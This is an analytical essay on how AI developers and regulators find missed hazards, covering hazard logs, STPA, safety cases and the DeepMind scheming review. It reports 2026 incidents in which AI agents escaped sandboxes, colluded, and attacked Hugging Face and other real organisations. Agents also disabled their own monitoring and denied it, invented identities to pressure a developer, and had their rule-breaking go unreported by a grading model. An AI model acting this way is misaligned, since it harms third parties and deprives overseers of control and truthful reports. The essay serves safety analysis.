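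Monitoring could help the open-ended risk search more than any other subject in the requests. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office told signatories at a meeting in July 2026 that analysis of how people use a model can form part of monitoring under Measure 3.5 and feed into the systemic risk assessment. Emotional dependence, for example, is much more likely to show up in months of real conversations than in a test before release. Mätzler also reports that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. These could give it evidence of risks that a provider had dropped or never considered.

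Someone at the AI Office has to use that evidence. In 2025 the experts who led the code's drafting complained that nobody there was responsible for following frontier AI developments and working out what they meant for the office. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit and a safety team of 100 people. Without such staff, the AI Office can check whether a company assessed the four specified risks, but it will find it harder to argue that the company should have identified a fifth risk.

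The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains part of the code in more detail. It includes a checklist for Measure 8.1, which requires companies to say who oversees, manages, monitors and checks their handling of systemic risk. Carlucci and colleagues found that developers' public documents describe some duties without naming who holds them, and the checklist should help with this. A similar checklist for Measure 2.1 could settle whether a risk is "specific to high-impact capabilities" only if weaker models do not pose it at all.

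The AI Office could also ask each signatory for the candidate risks it compiled under Measure 2.1, point (1)(a), and its reason for dropping each one it rejected. Companies should already have much of this on file under Measure 10.1, so the request would take them little extra work. If one company had kept emotional dependence and another had dropped it because small chatbots cause it too, the AI Office would have to decide which of them had read the act correctly.

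## Finding the hazards that a first analysis missed

Any first list of hazards is incomplete, whether a committee picked it or an STPA team derived it. Safety engineers expect this and keep looking for missed hazards for as long as a system is in use. AI developers have their own methods for finding missed hazards. Their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers several times in 2026, and these incidents provide some evidence of how well those methods work.

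### How safety engineers look again

Entries in a hazard log, the running record that Feakins and colleagues recommend for AI, come from the first analysis, and later from complaints, near misses and planned changes. At any moment the log gives managers a list of what is still open and who has to deal with it. In the invented pharmacy example, the entry for out-of-date doses might develop like this:

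| Month | Event | Change to the entry |
|---|---|---|
| March | The HAZOP team finds that the assistant can quote yesterday's dose | New safeguard: a pharmacist rings every patient whose dose changes. Closed |
| June | A patient takes the old dose for a day, unharmed | Reopened, because nobody rings patients at weekends |
| July | The chain starts copying changes every 15 minutes | Open until a test in August |
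| September | The supplier announces a new model version | Reopened for new tests |

The March entry shows a common weakness. Someone closed it because a safeguard existed on paper, and the chain discovered the gap in it only because a patient complained. A log also doesn't help find hazards that nobody reports.

In a change review, engineers work out which hazards and assumptions a proposed change affects, then list the analyses and tests to repeat. The review fails when nobody recognises something as a change. The pharmacy chain would probably review a new model version, but it might treat a cut in the pharmacists' hours as a budget decision and not review it.

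Accident investigators use methods such as CAST to identify the causes of an accident or near miss from its records, make recommendations and add new entries to the hazard log. They can learn only from things that have already gone wrong, and because they know the outcome, the causes tend to look more obvious than they were at the time.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, describe how the petroleum industry distinguishes "Known" from "Unknown" risks. A risk is Known once a company has formally documented it, with either a plan to reduce it or a manager's signature accepting it. Until then it is Unknown, even if an employee knows all about it. Companies investigate incidents and near misses largely to move risks from Unknown to Known.

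### How AI developers look again

In open-ended red-teaming, testers probe a model and produce transcripts, which staff can turn into new tests. The testers can find only what they think to try. Before the incidents of 2026, Anthropic had never given its models a hacking exercise that contained signs both that it was simulated and that it was real, and that could not be solved within the permitted scope. Anthropic has since added one and acknowledges that other gaps probably remain.

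OpenAI and Anthropic now also red-team the environments where they test models. Anthropic asks outside testers to have the model try to escape the sandbox before an evaluation begins, under close supervision and without internet access. OpenAI is developing automated attacks on its own research systems. These efforts cover some of the model's surroundings that red teams usually leave out, but they don't cover the people around it.

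Monitoring conversations, agents' actions and network traffic produces alerts, and it can also reveal new hazards if someone looks for patterns that no alert covers. But it works only where a company has set it up. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". For most of these, staff had reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

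Searches of old records can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered 141,006 test runs but left out a set that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission while collecting transcripts for METR, and found another break-in. A wider search then covered about 481 million transcripts. A first filter selected 9.2 million, about 2%, for Anthropic's model Claude to review. This search found the same incidents and no others as severe.

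Incident reports publicly describe events that someone has noticed and, ideally, list repairs. They often come late, and the company decides what to include. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI's reporting page listed 19 incidents this autumn. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI identified or published them months later. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. That would be close to combining a hazard log with accident investigation.

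A developer can use all of this to revise its safety framework, and may add a danger to the list or set a new threshold. A revision can also shorten the list. OpenAI's 2025 revision removed persuasion from its list and cut the framework's section on finding unknown categories of risk.

### The chance of having missed something

Collman, Rogero and Brewer raised a more basic objection in 2025 after examining five frameworks, including Anthropic's from March 2025 and OpenAI's from December 2023. They wrote in a series by individual authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, and don't speak for the institute as a whole.

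Even if a developer successfully guards against every route to disaster it can foresee, risk remains from routes that nobody foresaw and from dangerous abilities that the tests failed to detect. Collman and colleagues therefore want developers to estimate the chances that they will fail to anticipate a dangerous capability, that they will fail to detect one, and that safeguards will be inadequate, along with the overall risk that remains. None of the five frameworks included a process for making these estimates. Collman and colleagues argue that the companies were in effect assuming that anything missing from their frameworks was too unlikely to matter.

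Their best example is persuasion. Anthropic promised a compelling case that none of the threat models it left out carried substantial risk, but it excluded highly persuasive AI from its commitments because the capability was not yet understood well enough. Poor understanding is, if anything, a reason to worry more about a capability. Anthropic could have justified the exclusion with an estimate that the risk was below some percentage.

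It is hard to put a probability on a hazard nobody has thought of. Collman and colleagues answer that a company should state a guess, with wide uncertainty if necessary, and update it. A company can also get a rough count of the missing hazards with a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose two teams analyse the same system separately. The first finds 20 hazards, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so its 15 are probably about half of all the hazards, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five are missing.

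This works only if the teams are independent. Colleagues who share a blind spot will conclude that little is missing, so the estimate will usually be too low. The estimate also counts every hazard equally, though one of the five could carry most of the risk.

No developer seems to have replied to the essay directly. Some of its details are out of date, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both replaced the frameworks it examined. Anthropic now publishes risk reports with an overall judgement. In August 2026 it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This is more than the 2025 frameworks offered, but the rating is qualitative and covers a danger that Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic later accepted the essay's premise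 by admitting that other gaps in its tests probably remain, but it did not estimate how large they are.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in sandboxes and turned off some safeguards so that the results would reflect their full ability. The agents could install software through a shared service, which became their way out. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

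| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training, stuck on tasks they could not complete, probed the shared service and began leaving each other notes there | No response recorded |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the service | Around this time, one team saw the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents took administrator control of the service | On-call staff traced an alert to an evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
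| 4–7 July | Heavy activity by the agents made the service unavailable | Responders discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service and resumed cyber evaluations |
| 8–13 July | Agents got out through another flaw and attacked Hugging Face | No detection until an alert on 19 July |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

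OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages that drew other agents in. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. Earlier training had also rewarded some cheating and some probing of the surrounding computers, because the automatic graders checked only whether the result was correct.

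The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked. They could already produce the answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would check how they had got the answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check.

OpenAI's description of the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" is hard to accept, because more than a fifth of the tasks were apparently impossible, the evaluation's creators had warned that some might be, and OpenAI's own staff had already seen agents pass notes and reach the internet. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

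The account of those signs comes from OpenAI. METR's team of three spent six days at the company and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July, so it did not cover the events in training or OpenAI's response. It also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. But the part that METR did not check is easier to believe because it is unflattering to OpenAI.

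In the petroleum industry's terms, the risk was still "Unknown" at the end of May, although a team at OpenAI had seen it. The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages even after responders discovered the takeover on 5 July. CAST investigators would ask what the on-call staff believed on 27 June, and whether they thought they had the authority to stop a research team's work. Staff did not stop the evaluation in June and paused cyber evaluations too briefly in July, and both failures fit STPA's types of unsafe control action well.

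OpenAI's repairs include stronger isolation and wider monitoring, and it says the new monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. It also now expects staff to pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. That rule would probably have changed the outcome of the 27 June alert.

### Anthropic's tests on the open internet

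OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, describes three cases in which its models broke into real organisations. A later search found a fourth, from January 2026. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the outside company Irregular. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines connected.

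The scale was much smaller than at Hugging Face. The four incidents involved seven runs, each by a single agent working for roughly 10 to 34 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the situation.

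The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the activity, and the January incident went undetected for about seven months. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the first three incidents. That is a fair reading, because Anthropic began its review only two days after OpenAI's announcement.

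Anthropic also changed its mind about the causes. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models said they believed everything around them was simulated. After more experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real did not change Mythos 5's behaviour much until that evidence was unambiguous. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed this incident because it accepted the model's reasoning.

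An investigator who had stopped in July would have recorded only the open connection. That connection was still a cause, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that the task has a solution, state what is off limits and watch each run as it happens. The isolation check addresses an assumption that two companies shared and neither had checked, like the pharmacy's belief that its records were up to date.

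### Other incidents of 2026

Some of the other cases also came from tests. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test. The model invented identities to pressure a real software developer into accepting malicious code, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) also reported unauthorised actions by GPT-5.6 Sol in security evaluations. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reported that Australia's government opened a forensic investigation after an OpenAI agent reached private files on an internal government server and wrote files to it.

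OpenAI's page lists two critical incidents from June. In one, an agent that had been asked to find public information got into an organisation's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows of private data. In the other, an agent took 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had first blocked its request. A second AI model, which was grading this agent's work, did not consistently report the behaviour.

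In early October, OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring twice during routine programming. One turned off alerts to the security team because it applied an old instruction about not sending messages too broadly, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The other removed a program's link to the monitoring system and then denied doing so.

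In July a much smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The tip could have done harm, but it didn't because the police system marked it as spam.

Almost every developer lists biological weapons as a threat. Anthropic had assessed this danger and built filters to block help with such weapons, but The Next Web reported that the filters did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026.

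Publishing the lessons did not prevent similar trouble elsewhere. By October, OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned about what persistent agents do with tasks they can't complete. That month a research company, Trajectory Labs, studied persistence by giving agents a deliberately impossible task and telling them never to give up. About 40 of them began probing the live website of Epoch AI, an organisation that tests models, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

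The total number of incidents is unknown. OpenAI's page listed 19. *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (YAC News, 2026) reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging at least 80 losses of control. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and argues that every leading developer faces these risks. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. These counts almost certainly use different definitions of an incident, so they can't show whether the problem is growing.

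### Whether the lists had failed

For each incident, an analyst can check whether the danger was on the developer's list and whether a published threat model included the path that led to it.

| Incident | Danger on the list? | Path in a published threat model? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes, cyberattack | Partly: OpenAI had warned that models might escape its sandboxes, but apparently not that separate agents might join forces |
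| Anthropic's four break-ins | Yes, cyberattack | Apparently not |
| Australian government server | Yes, cyberattack | Partly, as for Hugging Face |
| Contractors' unfiltered chats | Yes, biological weapons | Apparently not |
| Weakened monitoring at OpenAI | Only on the secondary list, as undermining safeguards | Partly, though OpenAI's example was deliberate deception |
| False police tip | No | No |

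The middle column is somewhat reassuring for developers. The most serious incidents involved hacking, a danger most developers list, and OpenAI was running the July evaluation because it took that danger seriously. The models turned out to be about as good at hacking as OpenAI had feared. Adding 50 more dangers to the list would not obviously have protected Hugging Face.

But "cyberattack" is broad enough to fit almost any break-in by an AI agent, so the developers deserve only modest credit for naming it. The last column is more informative. The paths ran through test environments, a contractor's machines and a service for installing software. A framework organised around what a model can do gives staff little reason to examine these. Companies were also turning safeguards off where they expected the most dangerous behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that an exercise with only fictional targets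 may have looked low-risk, and that it needs to change how it models such threats.

A hazard analysis might have done better. The service for installing software was one of the few things connected to OpenAI's sandboxes, so any diagram of the sandboxes would have included it. A HAZOP team that applied the guide word "as well as" to that connection would have had to ask what besides software could pass through it. Carlucci and colleagues' June study of coding agents did list an agent's influence over its own monitoring as a hazard, four months before OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring. This was only a modest success, because OpenAI also had the same general danger on its secondary list.

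The right diagram is easy to draw in hindsight, and it might not have been enough. By 5 July OpenAI's staff had much stronger evidence than any HAZOP table could have given them, because agents had already reached the internet and taken over the service, but cyber evaluations were running again two days later. At that point OpenAI needed someone who had seen all the warnings and could keep the evaluations switched off.

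## Putting both methods into one safety argument

Before the break-ins of 2026, developers had identified hacking as a danger through threat modelling, and a hazard analysis might have found some of the paths that the agents took. Some researchers want developers to use both methods in a single safety case.

### What two teams could give each other

Mylius, who tried STPA on a coding agent, also described how an STPA team could work with a developer's other safety staff. The team would take some of its starting points from the staff's existing work and share its findings with them.

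| Existing work | What the STPA team takes from it | What the STPA team gives back |
|---|---|---|
| Threat models | The losses and hazards to analyse first | Causes that the threat models left out |
| Risk domains | A first list of hazards | Candidates for new domains |
| Tests of the model | Facts about what the model can do | Requirements for new tests |
| Capability thresholds | Conditions in which a command becomes unsafe | Abilities that need a threshold |
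| Emergency procedures | Commands to add to the control structure | Situations that need a procedure |
| Monitoring and incident reports | Evidence for or against the causes it has proposed | Gaps in what staff can see |

One of Mylius's scenarios suggests how combining the methods could change a developer's list of tracked capabilities. In the scenario, an agent persuades a human reviewer to approve harmful code, so the company's control over the agent depends partly on how persuasive the agent is. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 because it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. An STPA team could argue for tracking it again because it can weaken human review. The team might propose a threshold where reviewers approve twice as many planted faults after talking to the model as they do without it.

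The part of the exchange with the least evidence behind it is STPA's ability to find new domains. If threat modellers supply the hazards, the STPA team starts within the developer's existing domains, and Mylius's own analysis stayed within them. He recommends that researchers work through each exchange with examples, which would show whether STPA adds enough to justify the effort.

### From the top claim to the evidence

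Mylius also describes how to turn the results into a safety case, adapting a method by Ahlbrecht and colleagues. The developer makes a broad claim, then follows the steps of the STPA to divide it into narrower ones until evidence can support each. Here is one branch for the coding agent that might steal its company's code. Mylius gives the levels in general form, and the evidence in the last row is invented.

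| Level | What the developer claims or shows |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The agent is safe to use for research inside the company |
| Loss | The company will not lose its secret code |
| Hazard | The agent will not send sensitive data outside |
| Control action | Security staff will shut the agent down if it tries |
| Unsafe control action | They will not shut it down too late |
| Loss scenario | Pressure to finish urgent research will not delay them |
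| Evidence | A rule that lets the officer on duty stop any agent without a manager's consent, and the results of unannounced drills |

Threat modellers can help at the top of this branch by explaining why the code is worth stealing and who might want it. They can also help near the bottom, where a clever agent might time its theft for the night before a deadline. The STPA team supplies most of the branch in between.

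The structure also makes it harder to use good evidence for the wrong claim. OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 that it had built a "control room" that can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of a stop command. This is useful evidence that a shutdown works once somebody orders it, but it doesn't show how long staff will take to give the order, which was the problem before the Hugging Face attack.

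If a drill shows that the officer on duty still waits for a manager, the claim about late shutdowns fails, and the developer can follow the branch upwards to see which other claims are in doubt. Mylius thinks this would make a safety case much easier to update when the system changes.

He also thinks the pattern can build confidence that the developer has missed no cause. That depends on every division being complete. Suppose the list of losses covers 90% of the risk, and the hazards, unsafe control actions and scenarios each cover 90% of what the previous step covered. The finished argument then covers 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, of the risk, even though every branch of the diagram ends in evidence.

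Each time the argument divides a claim into parts, the developer therefore needs a reason to think that the parts cover the whole. The four types of unsafe control action provide part of that reason when the developer is listing unsafe control actions. Losses have no similar classification, so the developer would have to explain whom it consulted and which suggestions it rejected.

### Where other proposals get their hazards

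Under Campos and colleagues' risk management framework, the basis of SaferAI's scores, developers find risks through published research and open-ended red teaming. They then decide how much risk they will tolerate and translate this into a pair of limits, one on a "key risk indicator", such as a model's score on hacking tests, and one on a "key control indicator", such as the share of escape attempts that a sandbox stops. Once the model's score passes the first limit, the sandbox must stop at least the share of attempts set by the second.

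Campos and colleagues want developers to do much of this before the final training run, to reduce disruption. The pairs work well for connecting a known risk to a decision, but a hazard that neither researchers nor red-teamers have noticed won't get a pair. A developer could use STPA to work out how each risk might lead to harm. This would probably produce control indicators that a red team wouldn't, such as the time from an alert to a shutdown.

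*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) begins with the whole system and its context, whether the AI in it is narrow or general-purpose. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The argument is balanced because it covers safety alongside matters such as privacy and fairness, integrated because it joins the technical and social evidence, and grounded because it follows established safety practice. The developer must look for hazards in the setting and for new hazardous behaviour that comes from a frontier model's abilities.

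In theory, the BIG argument is the most natural place to combine both methods. An STPA of the pharmacy's assistant would cover the setting, and the model supplier's tests would cover abilities that the chain can't assess. But the BIG argument is a pattern, so somebody still has to do the analysis. Habli also co-wrote the paper by Feakins and colleagues, and the worked safety argument in that paper took both of its dangers from the usual list.

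*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is the most widely supported proposal and also the least binding. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It lists "system safety assessment" as a research area separate from evaluations, and links it to priorities that include clear processes within organisations for escalating concerns and reporting incidents.

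They also want fast, broad screening for unknown risks before a model's release. They raise this when discussing mental health and consumer protection, which most developers' catastrophe frameworks don't cover. They ask for trials of mental-health effects, with a gradual release staged like a clinical trial.

A research agenda doesn't oblige a company to search for anything. But Casper and colleagues also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. If they are right, developers have little reason to wait for better methods before trying the existing ones.

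### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

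The guidelines cover training only, and leave out how people use the finished model inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out. The hazards that they deal with include:

- training that rewards a model for cheating;
- a model that recognises a test and behaves differently in it;
- a model that learns to keep its intentions out of the written reasoning that monitors read;
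- an agent that escapes its sandbox or reaches a service outside it, such as an internet cache;
- changes to the transcripts that investigators would need after an incident.

A misaligned model may already have generated data for other models or graded their work. OpenAI therefore wants developers to be able to trace every such use and undo its effects, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

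Several of these hazards closely match what went wrong before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI describes the guidelines as its "current learnings", and a list drawn from past accidents is more likely to include the causes of the last accident than those of the next one.

None of the main headings that Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* is a hazard analysis. The closest is a heading for dissents, or "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has already failed and write down why. This can bring out a worry that a junior engineer has kept quiet about, but it still depends on what the participants think of and gives them no way to tell when they have covered the whole system.

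Mowshowitz, a commentator who is often critical of OpenAI, thinks the guidelines would be "miles ahead" of current practice if the company fully implemented them. He worries that they rely on listing risks, and doubts that the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count a model's attempt as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, much as safety engineers record near misses.

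The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, made a more basic objection. He thought OpenAI was treating training as something that must go ahead, with as few incidents as possible. In his view, a developer should first guarantee that training won't interfere with anyone else's systems, and if that is hard, it is the developer's problem. This requirement is very close to a safety constraint in STPA. Mowshowitz is less strict, and would accept some expected damage if the developer could pay for it and the worst case were limited.

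OpenAI has since moved towards Heelan's position. In November, it said that the responsible approach for now was to train frontier models without live internet access. It also said that it repeatedly had its strongest models try to get out. Its safety reviews now also cover internal use and release, which the September guidelines left out.

Other bodies are also focusing more on the period before release, where Feakins and colleagues had found AI safety cases lacking. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that risks now emerge during development itself and that several practices for managing them have fallen behind. The institute wants to work with developers on better practices and says it isn't seeking to impose requirements.

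### What reviewers found missing from DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind has published a safety case detailed enough for outsiders to take apart. It argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by "scheming", which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
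2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, according to tests.

For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues spent three months looking for flaws in DeepMind's argument. They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and its tests, but found no adequate description of the system. They could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. "Internal deployment" could have meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. DeepMind had also not published the kind of hazard analysis that usually supports a safety case.

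The reviewers therefore brainstormed their own scenarios for how AI could cause harm. In one group of scenarios, an AI system weakens the company's safeguards and a later model exploits the weakness. The first system could do this deliberately, or the safeguards could weaken because staff rely too much on AI. In the other group, a system does the damage directly. The reviewers warn that "mundane unreliability" could be enough to cause harm, even without misalignment. DeepMind's two premises don't cover that, because an unreliable model can cause harm without stealth or awareness.

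They also looked for cases where people caused great damage without hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital incidents were accidents, so they don't prove that a scheming model could succeed without stealth. A saboteur still has to get a harmful change past whoever checks it. But the incidents weaken DeepMind's supporting claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, since one accepted change was enough. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers set as their cutoff for severe financial harm. They chose their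 own cutoff because DeepMind had not said how much harm counts as severe.

DeepMind can fairly reply that a safety case about scheming need not cover mistakes. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or meant it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. They also had little contact with the company, and any hazard analysis missing from the case may exist in its files. But DeepMind should be able to say which document covers mistakes. The reviewers note that the company's own researchers have named mistakes as a category of risk that its framework leaves out.

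### Staff, delay and secrecy

A frontier developer could staff this work. Mylius's control structure has at least 24 commands, so with four types of unsafe control action there are at least 96 cells to analyse. If one person spent a day on each cell and its causes, this would take nearly five months, about as much labour as Google's pilot may have needed. The DeepMind review took six people one day a week for three months, or about four person-months. Doing both would therefore take around nine person-months.

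The time a review takes is a bigger problem. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra the month after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a three-month review of a model would finish after its successor was already in use. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a quicker review is possible.

A developer could have reviewers examine its sandboxes, monitoring and chain of command in advance, because these change less often than the models. For each new model, the reviewers would check only what had changed. Mylius expects much of an STPA to be reusable in this way, and suggests that companies share standard parts, as carmakers do with the software interfaces in their vehicles.

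Reusing an old analysis is risky because it may depend on the limits of an older model. The reviewers found such an assumption in DeepMind's testing schedule. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will too. But developers usually try to make those models more capable, and some of the abilities that would undermine the safety case also improve the product. The safety case should therefore state what new behaviour would invalidate it.

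Safety work can also delay training. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that stricter security for research environments caused OpenAI significant costs and delays. After an agent got limited internet access in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

These figures are a poor guide to what a hazard analysis would require, because OpenAI was rebuilding systems that were already in use. Mylius cites evidence from software engineering that defects become much more expensive to fix later in development. Analyzing the sandbox before anyone used it might have avoided some of the delay, though nobody can say how much.

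Companies also have good reasons to keep parts of a safety case private, since a detailed list of ways to defeat the monitoring would help a thief and possibly a model that read it. Barrett and colleagues would let a developer withhold such evidence from the public if the developer discloses that the evidence exists, explains which part of the argument it supports, and shows it to trusted reviewers where possible. Mylius also suggests sharing loss scenarios with governments so that officials can rehearse their response.

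DeepMind published its argument and received a long list of criticisms that a company publishing nothing would have avoided. Barrett and colleagues recognise that reviews like theirs could discourage disclosure. A rule requiring the same minimum from every developer would remove the advantage of staying silent.

### The Nimrod and the danger of paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently drawn up the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that careful work on the safety case could have exposed the design flaws behind the fire.

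The people involved had mostly assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown for some 30 years. Preparing the safety case became a matter of completing documents. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards marked "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to its customer when it presented the work as finished.

Haddon-Cave still wanted safety cases, but he proposed renaming them "risk cases" to focus attention on what could go wrong. He wanted them to be short, proportionate and easy to understand, and he wanted the people who operate a system to write much of the case. A 250-scenario STPA drafted by a language model could easily fail all of these tests.

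An AI developer could repeat the Nimrod team's mistake by reasoning that earlier models caused no catastrophe, so the new one will be fine. Mylius takes the inquiry as a reason to keep STPA "action-focused", with analysts concentrating on the most important losses and passing their results directly to decision-makers.

OpenAI's guidelines do connect the safety case to a decision. According to IT之家, several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. Senior research managers would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, which could make them take it seriously or give them a reason to mark hazards as closed. All the reviewers would work for OpenAI. Mowshowitz wants the board and technical staff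 to have a veto too.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what users had authorised. This shows that OpenAI will act on a bad result, but ordinary tests prompted the decision, so it doesn't show that a safety case would have changed anything. A developer could find out whether its safety cases affect its decisions by recording, for each one, which hazards led it to redesign a safeguard, alter a training run or postpone a release. If ten cases in a row led to no changes, an outside reviewer should ask whether anyone had used them.
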